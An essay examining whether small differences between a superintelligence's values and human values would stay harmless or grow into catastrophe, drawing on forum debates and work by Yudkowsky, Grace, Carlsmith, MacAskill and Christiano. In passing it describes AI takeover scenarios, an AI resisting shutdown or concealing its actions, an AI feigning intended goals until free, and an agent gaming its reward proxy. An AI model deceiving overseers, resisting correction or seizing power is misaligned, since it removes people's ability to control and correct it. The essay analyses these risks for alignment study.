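# Could a slightly misaligned superintelligence be harmless, or would small differences in values grow into catastrophe?

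## The claim, the objection and what the words mean

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people want them to. The problem is most serious for a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and persuasion. People might be unable to stop such a system or change its goals after switching it on. Builders of complicated machines seldom get everything right on the first attempt, so a superintelligence could well end up with goals slightly different from what people want. On one view, this error would do little harm, while on another it would grow with time and the system's power until it ruined almost everything.

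A short exchange in August 2022 states the disagreement plainly. It took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. On 7 August, Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace, posting as simeon_c and Amber Dawn (2022), published *Longtermists Should Work on AI*, which urged people who locate most moral value in the far future to turn their careers towards AI. They listed three possible results of creating a superintelligence: it is misaligned and kills everyone; it is "misaligned with our own objectives but is benign"; or it is aligned and helps people get more of whatever they care about. Campos and Ace gave the second case little weight, and a few lines later they concluded that AI will probably turn out either extremely good or extremely bad.

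The next morning Karl von Wendt, a German writer who publishes science fiction as Karl Olsberg, replied that he did not see how the middle case was possible. "There is nothing like 'a little misalignment'", he wrote. He argued that people can release an unstoppable AI only once and cannot take it back, and that its effects will be wide and long-lasting, so even a very slight difference between its goals and humanity's will add up and grow. He compared the release to launching an unsteerable rocket to Jupiter's moon Europa. Every parameter has to be exactly right at launch, and a single asteroid that nobody accounted for ruins the mission by pulling the rocket off course. Three days earlier von Wendt (2022), in *Where are the red lines for AI?*, had called any AI with a wrong goal and vastly more than human intelligence obviously dangerous, without distinguishing slightly wrong goals from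 very wrong ones.

Campos answered that an AI might be able to reflect on its own thinking well enough to figure out what is good and then maximise it, much as effective altruists try to do with part of their lives. He added that this mostly makes sense to someone who gives some credence to moral realism, the view that there are facts about what is good regardless of what anyone thinks. Von Wendt said he was not sure how that would work and did not pursue the point.

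Von Wendt and Campos were discussing somewhat different cases. Von Wendt had in mind an AI whose copy of human goals contains a small error. Campos described an AI that departs from human goals, perhaps by a lot, because it has found better ones. His answer works only if there is a moral truth and the AI both discovers it and acts on it.

Von Wendt's position is narrower than it sounds, because it covers only AIs that nobody can correct. In the same comment he allowed for an AI that is docile and corrigible, meaning willing to let its overseers correct it. He doubted that anyone could build one, but he compared it to a rocket that people can steer remotely and said he would call it fully aligned even if it needed occasional correction. His definition therefore excludes the most promising cases of small, repairable error from the "misaligned" class.

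In later comments, von Wendt also suggested that good treatment may not require matching goals. He wrote that he has no idea what his sons' goals are, so he cannot call his own goals aligned with theirs in any strict sense, but he cares about their wellbeing and independence. An AI that cared about people in this way might give them a chance. He does not think that training by reward can produce such care, and says that nobody knows how else to produce it.

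Another forum member, MathiasKB, objected to the list of three itself. He wrote that engineers can barely design a bicycle that works on the first try, and that the only evidence here was abstract models without any feedback. He thought there were many more possibilities, such as intelligence leveling off not far above the human range. His objection applies equally to the rocket and the benign superintelligence.

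### Goals, proxies and degrees of misalignment

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms even the most gifted people at almost everything, from scientific discovery to sound judgment and dealing with others. The definition covers only ability, not how the intellect works or what it is trying to achieve.

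Theorists usually describe that second matter with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Optimisation is the search for actions whose outcomes score highest. The search is stronger when it covers more actions and predicts their results better. Whether future AI systems will have goals this well defined is open to dispute, as Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, but most arguments on both sides assume they will.

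Nobody can write down a utility function for everything people care about, so developers use a proxy, a measurable or learned stand-in. In an example Thorstad retells, developers wanted a simulated agent to keep tomatoes watered and scored it on how few unwatered tomatoes were visible. This proxy was reasonable as long as the agent didn't block its own view, but the agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

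Writers define "misaligned" differently, and the differences affect the argument. In definitions collected by Thorstad, Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, while Leonard Dung compares a system's goals with the ones its designers want it to have. An AI that faithfully serves a reckless designer would be aligned under Dung's definition but misaligned under Ngo and Bales's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the word by behaviour, as a propensity to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Most of these definitions fit a broad sense in which a misaligned AI pursues goals that differ from those its makers, or people at large, would want.

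On any such definition, some misalignment is close to certain, and some of it is trivial. Thorstad imagines a system that places slightly too much value on situations in which humans drink green tea, a misalignment that would worry nobody. He argues that getting from misalignment to disaster requires a much stronger sense of the word, and he offers two candidates. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI counts some kinds of human disempowerment as significantly less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of that goal outweighs the badness of disempowering people.

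The line between the tea drinker and the swamped AI is not sharp. Suppose an AI scores human disempowerment at minus one million points and gives each cup of green tea a surplus of a thousandth of a point. A billion cups would then cancel the penalty. Whether the surplus is trivial therefore depends on how many cups the AI could produce and whether it values the billionth as much as the first.

"Slightly misaligned" therefore needs a measure that does not already contain the answer. If it means "misaligned in a way that does little damage", the benign case is true by definition. A cleaner way to put it uses two utility functions. Let U be the one people would endorse and V the one the AI has. The AI picks the action that scores highest on V, call it *a*; people would have wanted the action that scores highest on U, call it *b*. The loss, measured by people's own function, is

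U(*b*) − U(*a*),

and theorists call it regret. Slight misalignment is a statement about the distance between U and V. Harmlessness is a statement about regret. Von Wendt in effect denies that a small distance keeps regret small, at least when nobody can intervene.

### Harmless by which standard

A benign AI leaves people no worse off, but people use at least three standards to judge whether an AI is benign. The weakest requires only that humanity survive. A stronger one requires that people live well, with health, freedom and enough of what they want. The most demanding requires that the future be close to the best possible.

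In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts numbers on the last of these. An essay in that series, written with Fin Moorhouse, defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a near-best future as one with at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least 50%. The percentages are based on comparing gambles with certain outcomes. A near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between the near-best future and early extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

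One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios, with a small addition, shows how the standards differ. In what they call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people live at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. People bargain instead of fighting wars, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. If a superintelligence provided all this within the solar system but spent the rest of the galaxy on something worthless, humanity would survive and everyone would live well. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a civilisation flourishing across the whole galaxy could have billions of times the value of one that never left the solar system. If value is proportional to the number of good lives, this outcome has perhaps a billionth of the value that was available. Someone who sees no great loss in happy people never coming to exist would judge it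 far more kindly. The question of why small errors in values might lose so much concerns value fragility, the claim that slightly different values, each strongly optimised, lead to futures of very different worth.

The forum exchange shifted between these standards. Von Wendt was worried about survival and wrote of humanity's "only chance" for it. In simeon_c and Amber Dawn's list, "benign" falls between an AI that kills everyone and one that helps. To a longtermist, that benign outcome is an enormous missed opportunity even if everybody lives. In his reply, Campos defended the benign case with the example of an AI that maximises the good, which would be aiming at the near-best.

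Falling short of the most demanding standard also does not show that an AI has made things worse. MacAskill thinks that even if humanity avoids extinction and AI takeover, it should expect a future less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one. If he is right, people would mostly fall short of that standard even without a misaligned AI.

Disempowerment is hard to place among the three. People might live comfortably for ever with no say in how the world is run. They would have survived in the ordinary sense, but MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as a failure to survive. In Joe Carlsmith's well-known argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity, which Thorstad sets out premise by premise, the step from "AI disempowers humanity" to "this is an existential catastrophe" is a separate premise that a reader can reject.

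### Four ways for a difference to grow

Von Wendt's sentence about differences adding up gives no mechanism. simeon_c and Amber Dawn had reasoned similarly in their post, arguing that a minor rise in the growth rate of good things makes a huge difference later, just as small differences in how fast covid spread had huge effects on how many people caught it. Growth and viral spread compound because each round multiplies the last, but for an error in an AI's goals there are at least four possible mechanisms, and they need different evidence.

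- Stronger optimisation. A more capable AI searches more widely and so finds actions that score well on its goal and badly on the one people had in mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Thorstad quotes, imagines a superintelligence that people ask to cure cancer as fast as possible, and that gives every living person tumours in order to run more trials.
- Longer time. The AI gets no stronger and its goal stays the same, but it acts on the error year after year and the consequences accumulate.
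- Unfamiliar situations. The AI's goal agrees with the intended one wherever its developers looked, and parts from it elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin which always lay in the same place; when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
- Successors. An AI designs or trains the next AI and passes on its goals imperfectly, so that each generation may add an error of its own to those it inherits.

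The rocket illustrates only part of this list. The longer it flies, the further it misses, which corresponds to longer time, and the stray asteroid is roughly an unfamiliar situation. But a rocket does not search for clever ways to satisfy a badly worded target, and it does not build more rockets. We can therefore use a mission record to test the comparison for time and unfamiliar situations, but we can learn little from it about optimisation or successors.

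The other half of von Wendt's objection is irreversibility, which means that nobody can repair a difference in values, whether or not it is growing. An error that stays small but can't be fixed might be a permanent nuisance, like the surplus of green tea. A fast-growing error may do limited damage if people notice it in time and can still retrain the system. Von Wendt's conclusion therefore depends on both growth and irreversibility, unless the error is disastrous from the start.

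Irreversibility also comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. People might still recover in the first case, but not in the second. A misaligned system could help cause this loss by concealing what it does or resisting shutdown so that it can keep pursuing its goal. The report distinguishes this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions. Even in hindsight, it might be hard to say when a passive loss became impossible to correct.

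## Why a small gap in values might cost almost everything

The best-known argument for value fragility is a set of thought experiments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagined minds that share all but one part of what people value.

One of these minds lacks only boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds a single superb experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. Yudkowsky argues that a mind that maximises a score explores new options only while exploring is likely to raise that score. After that, it keeps repeating the best option it has found. People want novelty for its own sake, but he thinks evolution happened to make them that way and that most possible minds would lack the desire.

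Yudkowsky imagined a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy most but does not care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. He also imagined the opposite, a mind that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so it cannot enjoy them. He said he did not know whether such a mind is possible.

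He concluded that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless, though he added, "Not every single blow will shatter all value". He said he would have no problem with a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to share. But he thought such a future would come about only if whatever steers it has "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" (metamorals are roughly the standards by which people judge and revise their morals). Otherwise he expected the future to contain almost nothing of worth.

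Yudkowsky had anticipated a reply like Campos's, that such an intelligent mind would surely notice its mistake and rewrite its goals. He thought endless repetition is a mistake only by human standards, and a mind without those standards has no reason to apply them. An AI that wants only paperclips, his usual example, picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips.

These thought experiments depend on the reader sharing Yudkowsky's verdicts about the three futures. If the reader does, they show that maximising some near-copies of human values would be terrible, but not how often the errors in a real AI's goals would be of that kind.

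### Missing parts and slight errors

Each of Yudkowsky's minds is missing a whole component of human values. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that this is an odd meaning of "fragile". She agreed that value may not survive removing a component entirely, but said this implies little about smaller errors, which she thought were the relevant ones for an AI that learns its goals from large amounts of data.

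Grace compared values with faces. A face without a nose does not look like a typical human face, so someone could call faces fragile too. But programs that learn to generate faces from photographs do not leave out noses. Almost none of the artificial faces Grace looked at had an unusual shape, although she once saw one that was neon green goo. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace guessed that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion that values are fragile after deep learning changed the method.

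She also did not know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be disastrous. She wondered whether it would be an AI with a slightly different concept of justice, or one that values satisfaction a little too much relative to joy. An AI might, she suggested, see how little people do to change things, conclude that they want everything to stay roughly as it is, and crush any effort to improve it.

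Grace's reassurance applies only to the errors an AI makes because it learns human values from a finite number of examples, and more data will reduce those errors. But training might also produce an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own. Grace accepted that such an AI could have just about any goals, in which case the gap would not be small. She also allowed that the tolerable error could vary by direction and even be zero in some. Her position is therefore fairly close to that of Yudkowsky, who claimed only that some losses are fatal. They disagree mainly about whether a trained AI would err in the fatal directions.

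The comparison with faces has a weakness, because a face generator produces typical faces while an optimiser looks for the outcome with the highest score. Someone who wants a really good essay does not want the most typical one. When researchers search for the image that makes part of a neural network respond most strongly, they tend to get noise and fine patterns that don't resemble anything recognisable. An AI that did roughly what a typical person would do would be like the face generator, but one that searched for the world that best fits its learned idea of human values would be more like the image search. We can infer little about what it would find from the quality of generated faces.

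### Small by what measure

Grace had made the same comparison in an earlier post, and other researchers argued about it in the comments. Alignment theorist John Wentworth objected that nobody had said what "small" means. Outcomes that seem similar to a person may be far apart in an AI's internal picture of the world, and vice versa. For example, an AI that represents people only by their behaviour would barely distinguish a conscious person from an unconscious machine that acts the same way. To Yudkowsky, that difference could determine whether the future is good or empty.

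The choice of measure also affects a stronger claim of Yudkowsky's, which covers small errors as well as missing components. Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* quotes him as writing that if you start with an exact 1000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and begin to mutate it, the value of what an AI creates from it falls off rapidly. But changing a few bytes can break almost any computer program, so by that measure a great many things are fragile. An AI that learns from examples makes a different kind of error, and the number of wrong bytes is a poor guide to how bad those errors are.

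Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that machine learning seems good at finding the right measure, since trained systems recognise objects and speech well even though simple handwritten rules for these tasks would be very fragile. Wentworth answered that a network can become excellent at predicting images without measuring similarity the way people do. He also saw no reliable way to check whether a network had learned the human measure. It turned out that Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted the kind of assurance an engineer needs before building the world's largest bridge.

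Alex Turner, who reviewed the discussion a year later, thought most participants had left out a step. He argued that fragility measures how much the worth of the outcome changes when someone slightly changes the motives of whoever shapes it, and that this depends on what is changed and what happens next. Changing the utility function of an agent that maximises it is different from changing the data on which an agent trains. A maximiser may also do great harm with a flawed goal that would be safe in a milder optimiser, such as one that picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the best. Turner therefore thought people were talking past each other. Someone who expects a single maximiser to take over quickly will call value fragile, while someone who expects many modest systems to keep one another in check will say it isn't, even if they agree on how to measure the distance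 between values.

Wentworth later offered a picture that includes both points, in which value is a hill with the best outcome at the top. The hill is steep on some sides and almost flat on others, so a step of the same length can lose a great deal of value or almost none. If limits on what the AI can do keep it on the flat sides, its errors will do little harm. He warned that the picture has many problems, but it helps explain how Grace and Yudkowsky could both be right about their own examples.

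For example, suppose an AI divides one unit of resources between happiness, *x*, and variety, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 1. People want both and value the result at √(*xy*), so an even split is best for them, with a value of 0.5.

One AI has the right kind of goal but slightly wrong weights, so it maximises *x*^0.55 · *y*^0.45. It spends 55% on happiness and 45% on variety. By people's standard the result is worth about 0.4975, a loss of half a percent. A second AI has the same weights but adds the two goods instead of multiplying them, so it maximises 0.55*x* + 0.45*y*. At the even split its score is 0.5, the same as people's. But it can always raise its score by moving resources from variety to happiness, so it ends up with no variety, and the result is worth nothing to people.

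The second AI does so much damage only because it raises its score as high as it can. If it started from the even split and stopped as soon as its score reached 0.505, it would also end at 55% and 45%, and people would lose the same half a percent. The two ways of scoring outcomes give nearly the same results around the even split and very different results at the extreme, a pattern called extremal Goodhart. So Grace's AI that values satisfaction a little too much relative to joy could be harmless or ruinous, depending on whether it understands that people want some of each and how far it pushes its score.

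### Carlsmith's definitions

The philosopher Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that, when two agents have slightly different values, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will by default be worth little by the other's. The definition applies in both directions, so an AI with slightly wrong values might value people's ideal future as little as people would value the AI's.

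The first version of the definition uses the values each agent would hold on reflection, which roughly means after thinking things through and settling its inner contradictions. Carlsmith treats whether value is fragile as a separate question from whether reflection brings different minds together. Even if value is fragile, minds that start out somewhat different might all reach the same values on reflection, which would close the gap before anyone optimised anything. Or reflection might leave small differences that turn out not to matter much. Reflection must fail to remove the differences, and value must be fragile, before it follows that two agents who differ slightly today would find each other's ideal futures almost worthless.

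Carlsmith says the closest thing he has found to a formal argument is extremal Goodhart. When an agent searches a limited set of familiar options, a slightly wrong utility function and the true one may rank them similarly. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger set, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, you can't infer anything about an outcome's true worth from its top score on the wrong function, so you would expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider close to worthless. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down.

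Agents with different goals can sometimes both get what they want. If one wants at least one paperclip and another wants as many as possible, a world full of paperclips would satisfy both. People who care only about preventing suffering would be fairly content with a universe of staples or bare rock, so most goals an AI might have would not threaten what they value. An AI that cared even a little about how things go by other people's standards might also leave them something worthwhile.

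Carlsmith also worries that paperclips are a poor example of a small difference in values, because they are very different from human flourishing. Even someone who pursued paperclips in a relaxed way would create very little of what people want. He suggests imagining instead an AI that tries to be "helpful, harmless and honest", a common aim in training AI assistants, but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. He finds it much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimise, and in what situations, before it behaved radically differently from an AI with the normal ideas.

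Suppose an AI counted a tactful silence as a lie. If it treated honesty as a rule for its own conversations, this would be a minor nuisance. The error would probably become catastrophic only if the AI instead tried to increase the amount of honesty in the world, perhaps by stopping people from keeping things to themselves. Its odd concept of lying would not by itself make it do that.

### Whether people would be just as dangerous to one another

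The extremal Goodhart argument applies to people as well as machines. People also differ slightly in their values, so Carlsmith asks why a future that one person optimised to the extreme would not be worthless to almost everyone else.

He points out that some people endorse the values that Yudkowsky treats as fatal. Some of his friends would accept a universe that repeats the best possible moment, or one in which people have perfect experiences inside a machine with no contact with reality. If they still held these views on reflection and had the power to act on them, then by Yudkowsky's standard they would destroy everything of value.

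Carlsmith illustrates how this could happen between well-meaning people with a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. Moral systems agree about everyday cases, such as that it is good to give to charity and wrong to steal from the poor, much as several train lines may share the same track through a city. In more extreme cases the systems diverge, as the lines do further out. Alexander jokes that utilitarianism taken far enough would have you fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Carlsmith adds the example of two kinds of utilitarian who have similar brains and ways of thinking and read the same blogs. One wants as much bliss as possible, while the other cares only about removing suffering and would most like nothing to exist at all.

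People's values might converge after enough reflection, since people have similar brains, genes and upbringings and so have more in common with one another than with an AI. But Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky himself has argued that reality corrects false beliefs but not a choice of utility function, so many different sets of values can survive reflection. If that is a reason to worry about AIs, it seems to be a reason to worry about people too.

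Carlsmith then points out that, by the same reasoning, a person could trust nobody with the future except themselves at this very moment, because even their own values change a little when they read a book or fall in love. Neither he nor Yudkowsky believes this. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip-maximizing AI, both at not killing everyone and at making the future a good place to live.

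This would refute value fragility if we knew that an ordinary person with unlimited power would create a future that others found good, but nobody has ever had such power. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay offered some indirect evidence. If adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, then ordinary population growth should be bad for us, and it doesn't seem to be. The commenter doubted that a person would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. This is a good reason to reject the idea that living alongside people with other values is harmful in itself, but it is weaker evidence about a single optimiser that nobody can stop, because each of those 8 billion people is constrained by the others.

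The human comparison therefore extends the fragility claim to people without refuting it, which is awkward for anyone who wants to apply the claim only to AI. They must either accept that almost any human ruler of the universe would waste it, or explain what makes people safer. Perhaps people's selfish desires level off, so that beyond some point more resources hardly matter to them and most of the universe is left for aims that others share. But Carlsmith asks why we wouldn't then give an AI desires that level off too. And if people are safer because they learned their values from one another, an AI that learned from human examples might get some of the same benefit.

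Grace argues that the differences between people's values are a reason to tolerate some difference in an AI's. In her view, human values cover a region, and even one person might end up in different parts of it depending on how their reflection went. An AI with values inside this region would therefore be no worse for you, on average, than leaving the long-run future to some other human. She is comparing this outcome with the future people could otherwise expect, and she grants that the loss might still be huge for someone whose own values would have led to a much better future.

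Carlsmith uses the human case to suggest that much of the danger comes from letting anyone optimise the universe without limits. People have always lived with others whose values differ from theirs, partly because laws and rival powers prevent any one person from taking over. Having many AIs would not by itself recreate this protection. If one wanted staples and another thumbtacks, they might divide the universe between them and leave nothing that people care about. Carlsmith thinks that goodness needs some power behind it, at least enough to protect it.

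### How narrow the target is

By the most demanding standard of harmlessness, a future can fail even if everyone in it is happy. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how many of the futures humanity might reach would come close to the best feasible one. They compare reaching such a future to sailing to an island, which is easier if the island is large, the crew can navigate, or the ship can send out smaller boats. Their essay is about the island's size, which represents the share of possible futures that are close to the best, and they conclude that it is probably small.

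Much of Moorhouse and MacAskill's evidence is a list of mistakes that a rich and peaceful society could make without noticing. It might create too few people, or too many people whose lives are only moderately good. It might own conscious digital beings as it owns software today, or give them the vote and soon have them outnumber human voters. It might hand out distant galaxies to whoever reaches them first. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which choices are right, but they argue that often none is safe, because whatever society does will be a terrible loss according to some reasonable moral view. They add that societies have overlooked such mistakes before, since most people after the invention of farming lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or other great wrongs, which were often not obvious to anyone at the time.

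Their discussion of wellbeing also offers a possible example of the slight but catastrophic difference that Grace asked for. Philosophers have three main theories of what makes a life go well: good experiences, getting what you want, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today these theories have similar practical implications, because money, health and education help on all three. With very advanced technology, their implications could differ. Someone who cared only about experience might fill the future with "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss but with no real autonomy or growth. If the list theory is right, that future would lose almost everything of value. But a world of rich and varied lives might be wasteful if the experience theory is right, because the same resources could have produced far more bliss.

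An AI that learned from people's present choices could therefore pick up any of the three theories and behave well for a long time. Its error would be a position that philosophers take seriously, so it would not be obvious. The difference would become catastrophic only if the AI also had the power and the inclination to rebuild the world around its theory.

How much value a mistake removes also depends on how the components of value combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that these components may multiply together. A person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression may be much closer to an average life than to the best one, and a future of happy, free clones might likewise be far from ideal. The table compares multiplying with averaging for a future with ten components of value, each scored from 0 to 1.

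| The ten components | Value if it is their average | Value if it is their product |
|---|---|---|
| Each 99% right | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Each 90% right | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Nine perfect, one missing | 0.90 | 0 |

Ten components that are each 90% right average 0.9, but their product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That is below the 50% mark for what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a mostly-great future. The last row is Yudkowsky's case, in which one missing part destroys all the value. The first row is closer to what Grace expects from a trained AI, and even with multiplication it loses only about a tenth of the value. Multiplying makes errors more damaging, but small errors in a few components still cause fairly small losses. The losses become ruinous only if there are very many components or if something makes the errors larger. For example, a hundred components that are each 99% right have a product of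 about 0.37.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a harsher model, in which a future's value is the product of five components, each equally likely to score anything between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them is worth 0.48. If 0.48 is taken as the value of the best feasible future, only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good.

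These low numbers come from letting every component vary over the whole range. If the five scores fell between 0.9 and 1 instead, the average future would be worth about 0.77. The harsher model describes a society that drifts into its choices, because Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking what happens without any serious effort to aim for the best outcome. An AI with nearly human values would be aiming at something close to that outcome. A narrow target makes its task harder, but we can't infer from that how far off its aim would be.

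Whether the target is narrow depends on the moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if it counts few futures as close to the best, and "easygoing" if it counts many. On the fussiest plausible views, value grows in proportion to resources, so even a perfect society would fall far short of the best future if it filled only one of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think the best uses of resources probably produce far more value than nearly all others. If so, a near-best society would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way.

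Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that putting an upper limit on value, so that beyond some point more good things add hardly anything, is the obvious way to make a view more easygoing but works less often than it seems to. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, then humanity contributes too little to bring the total noticeably closer to the limit, and more resources still mean proportionally more value. A limit on the difference that humanity makes is more easygoing. But if good and bad things count separately, each with its own limit, then spending even a tiny share of resources on bad things can keep a future from being mostly great. They find one kind of view that is plausibly easygoing, in which the limit applies to the net total of good and bad, but they think it has serious problems of its own.

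Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion also requires some uncomfortable choices. If they are right, we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. If value grows in proportion to resources, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than certain happiness for everyone within the solar system. They admit that such views can seem fanatical. A reader who would refuse both gambles has some reason to think that near-misses lose less value than they claim, although they would answer that every consistent view with that result has other problems.

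### When values need to be exactly right

A future that is merely good for the people in it may require a much less precise match between an AI's values and human values. The precision needed also depends on what people ask the AI to do. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He wrote the essay partly in reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic.

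He accepts, for the sake of argument, that if an AI optimises extremely hard for long-term goals for the world that are not exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless to people, and that current training methods are unlikely to get such goals exactly right. But he thinks this shows only that nobody should use these methods to try to build an AI that could be trusted to run the universe without correction. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and that refuse, even when they have the chance, to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power.

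Carlsmith thinks this leaves more room for error, because safety depends mostly on which actions the AI rejects, and it can reject the dangerous ones for strange reasons. He compares the AI to a program that classifies images. Such programs process images differently from people, and someone trying to fool one can find pictures that it gets wrong but no human would. The programs can still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. Similarly, an AI would need to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets, but it would not need to agree with people about every imaginable case.

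The comparison helps less as the AI becomes more capable. A program that mislabels a photograph seldom gets a chance to do anything else as a result, while a single mistaken decision to seize power could have permanent effects. An AI with long-term goals might also look for a plan that its rules do not quite forbid, and people would find it harder to predict when this might happen if its motives were strange. Carlsmith acknowledges these problems and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have alien motives. He is more hopeful about somewhat less capable systems, which he wants people to use for research on making the next generation safe.

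## How a superintelligence with other goals might still leave people well off

Carlsmith's hope depends on AIs that refuse to seize power. Other arguments for a benign outcome allow for a superintelligence that pursues its own goals and might be strong enough to impose them. It might spare people because doing so would take almost none of its resources, or cooperate because conflict would probably leave it worse off. It might work out what is truly good, or its own life might be valuable. None of these arguments requires the AI's goals to match human values closely, so they could hold even if value is fragile.

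### Sparing people would be cheap

The Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose very little energy. Sparing people could also slow its growth. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, supposes that misaligned AIs have taken over and are expanding their industry as fast as they can, which would kill everyone as a side effect, perhaps by boiling the oceans. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay this expansion by less than a month. By his estimate, the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, or perhaps a trillionth if they kept people only as digital copies.

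An AI would therefore need to care about people only very slightly, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks it plausibly would. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprints his comments along with several replies. He defines "kindness" as caring whether the weak creatures that happen to exist get what they want. People have a little of this kindness toward cows, although they kill cows when they gain from it. Christiano thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on such creatures. Anyone confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth is predicting that it would be a million times less kind than humanity, the only example we have.

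Christiano sees no good reason for that prediction. Evolution was not directed at making people kind, whereas developers train AIs to imitate kind people and to behave kindly. He also thinks that the more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight just because Earth receives only 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for the same fraction of his fortune of about $170 billion, which is $77. Arnault would not give a stranger $77 just because he could afford it. People could not count on trading for the sunlight either, since a superintelligence could probably use it to make anything it wanted more efficiently than they could.

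This refutes the idea Yudkowsky was targeting, that people are safe because the solar system is large, but it does not refute Christiano's argument. Christiano claims that an AI would want people to survive, at least a little, and Yudkowsky agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on something he wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares address that claim in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would pick up such a preference, and argue that even if it did, its other preferences would distort that one. Many people want to conserve nature, but if they could redesign it, they would probably get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that liked having humans around might similarly want to change them.

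Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how even an undistorted wish for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't present these examples as predictions, but they think very few of the ways to care slightly about people would give people a good future.

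Christiano thought a similar argument from Soares greatly overstated how precise the caring has to be. He argued that if ordinary people tried to help a weaker species that could talk, they would ask it what it wanted, and if it did not want to die, they would try something else. Soares replied that the danger was less obvious, because the creatures might agree to each step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compared them to teenagers given the power to commit permanently to whatever philosophy they hold at the time. But he also moved slightly towards Christiano's view, saying he now found it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

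Their disagreement repeats the dispute about value fragility on a smaller scale. If an AI's concern for people limits what it does to them, a slightly wrong version of that concern would still protect them from most harm. If the AI instead tries to improve people as much as the resources it sets aside for them allow, keeping those resources small would do little to protect them, because a billionth of the reachable universe would be more than enough to remake everyone on Earth.

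Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that an AI's kindness would last once the AI thought hard about it. The AI might see no reason to favour the creatures that happen to exist over better ones it could create. Christiano replied that such impartiality is typical of utilitarians but rare in other people. Habryka thought it more likely than not that he would become this impartial himself, so his doubt applies to human kindness too.

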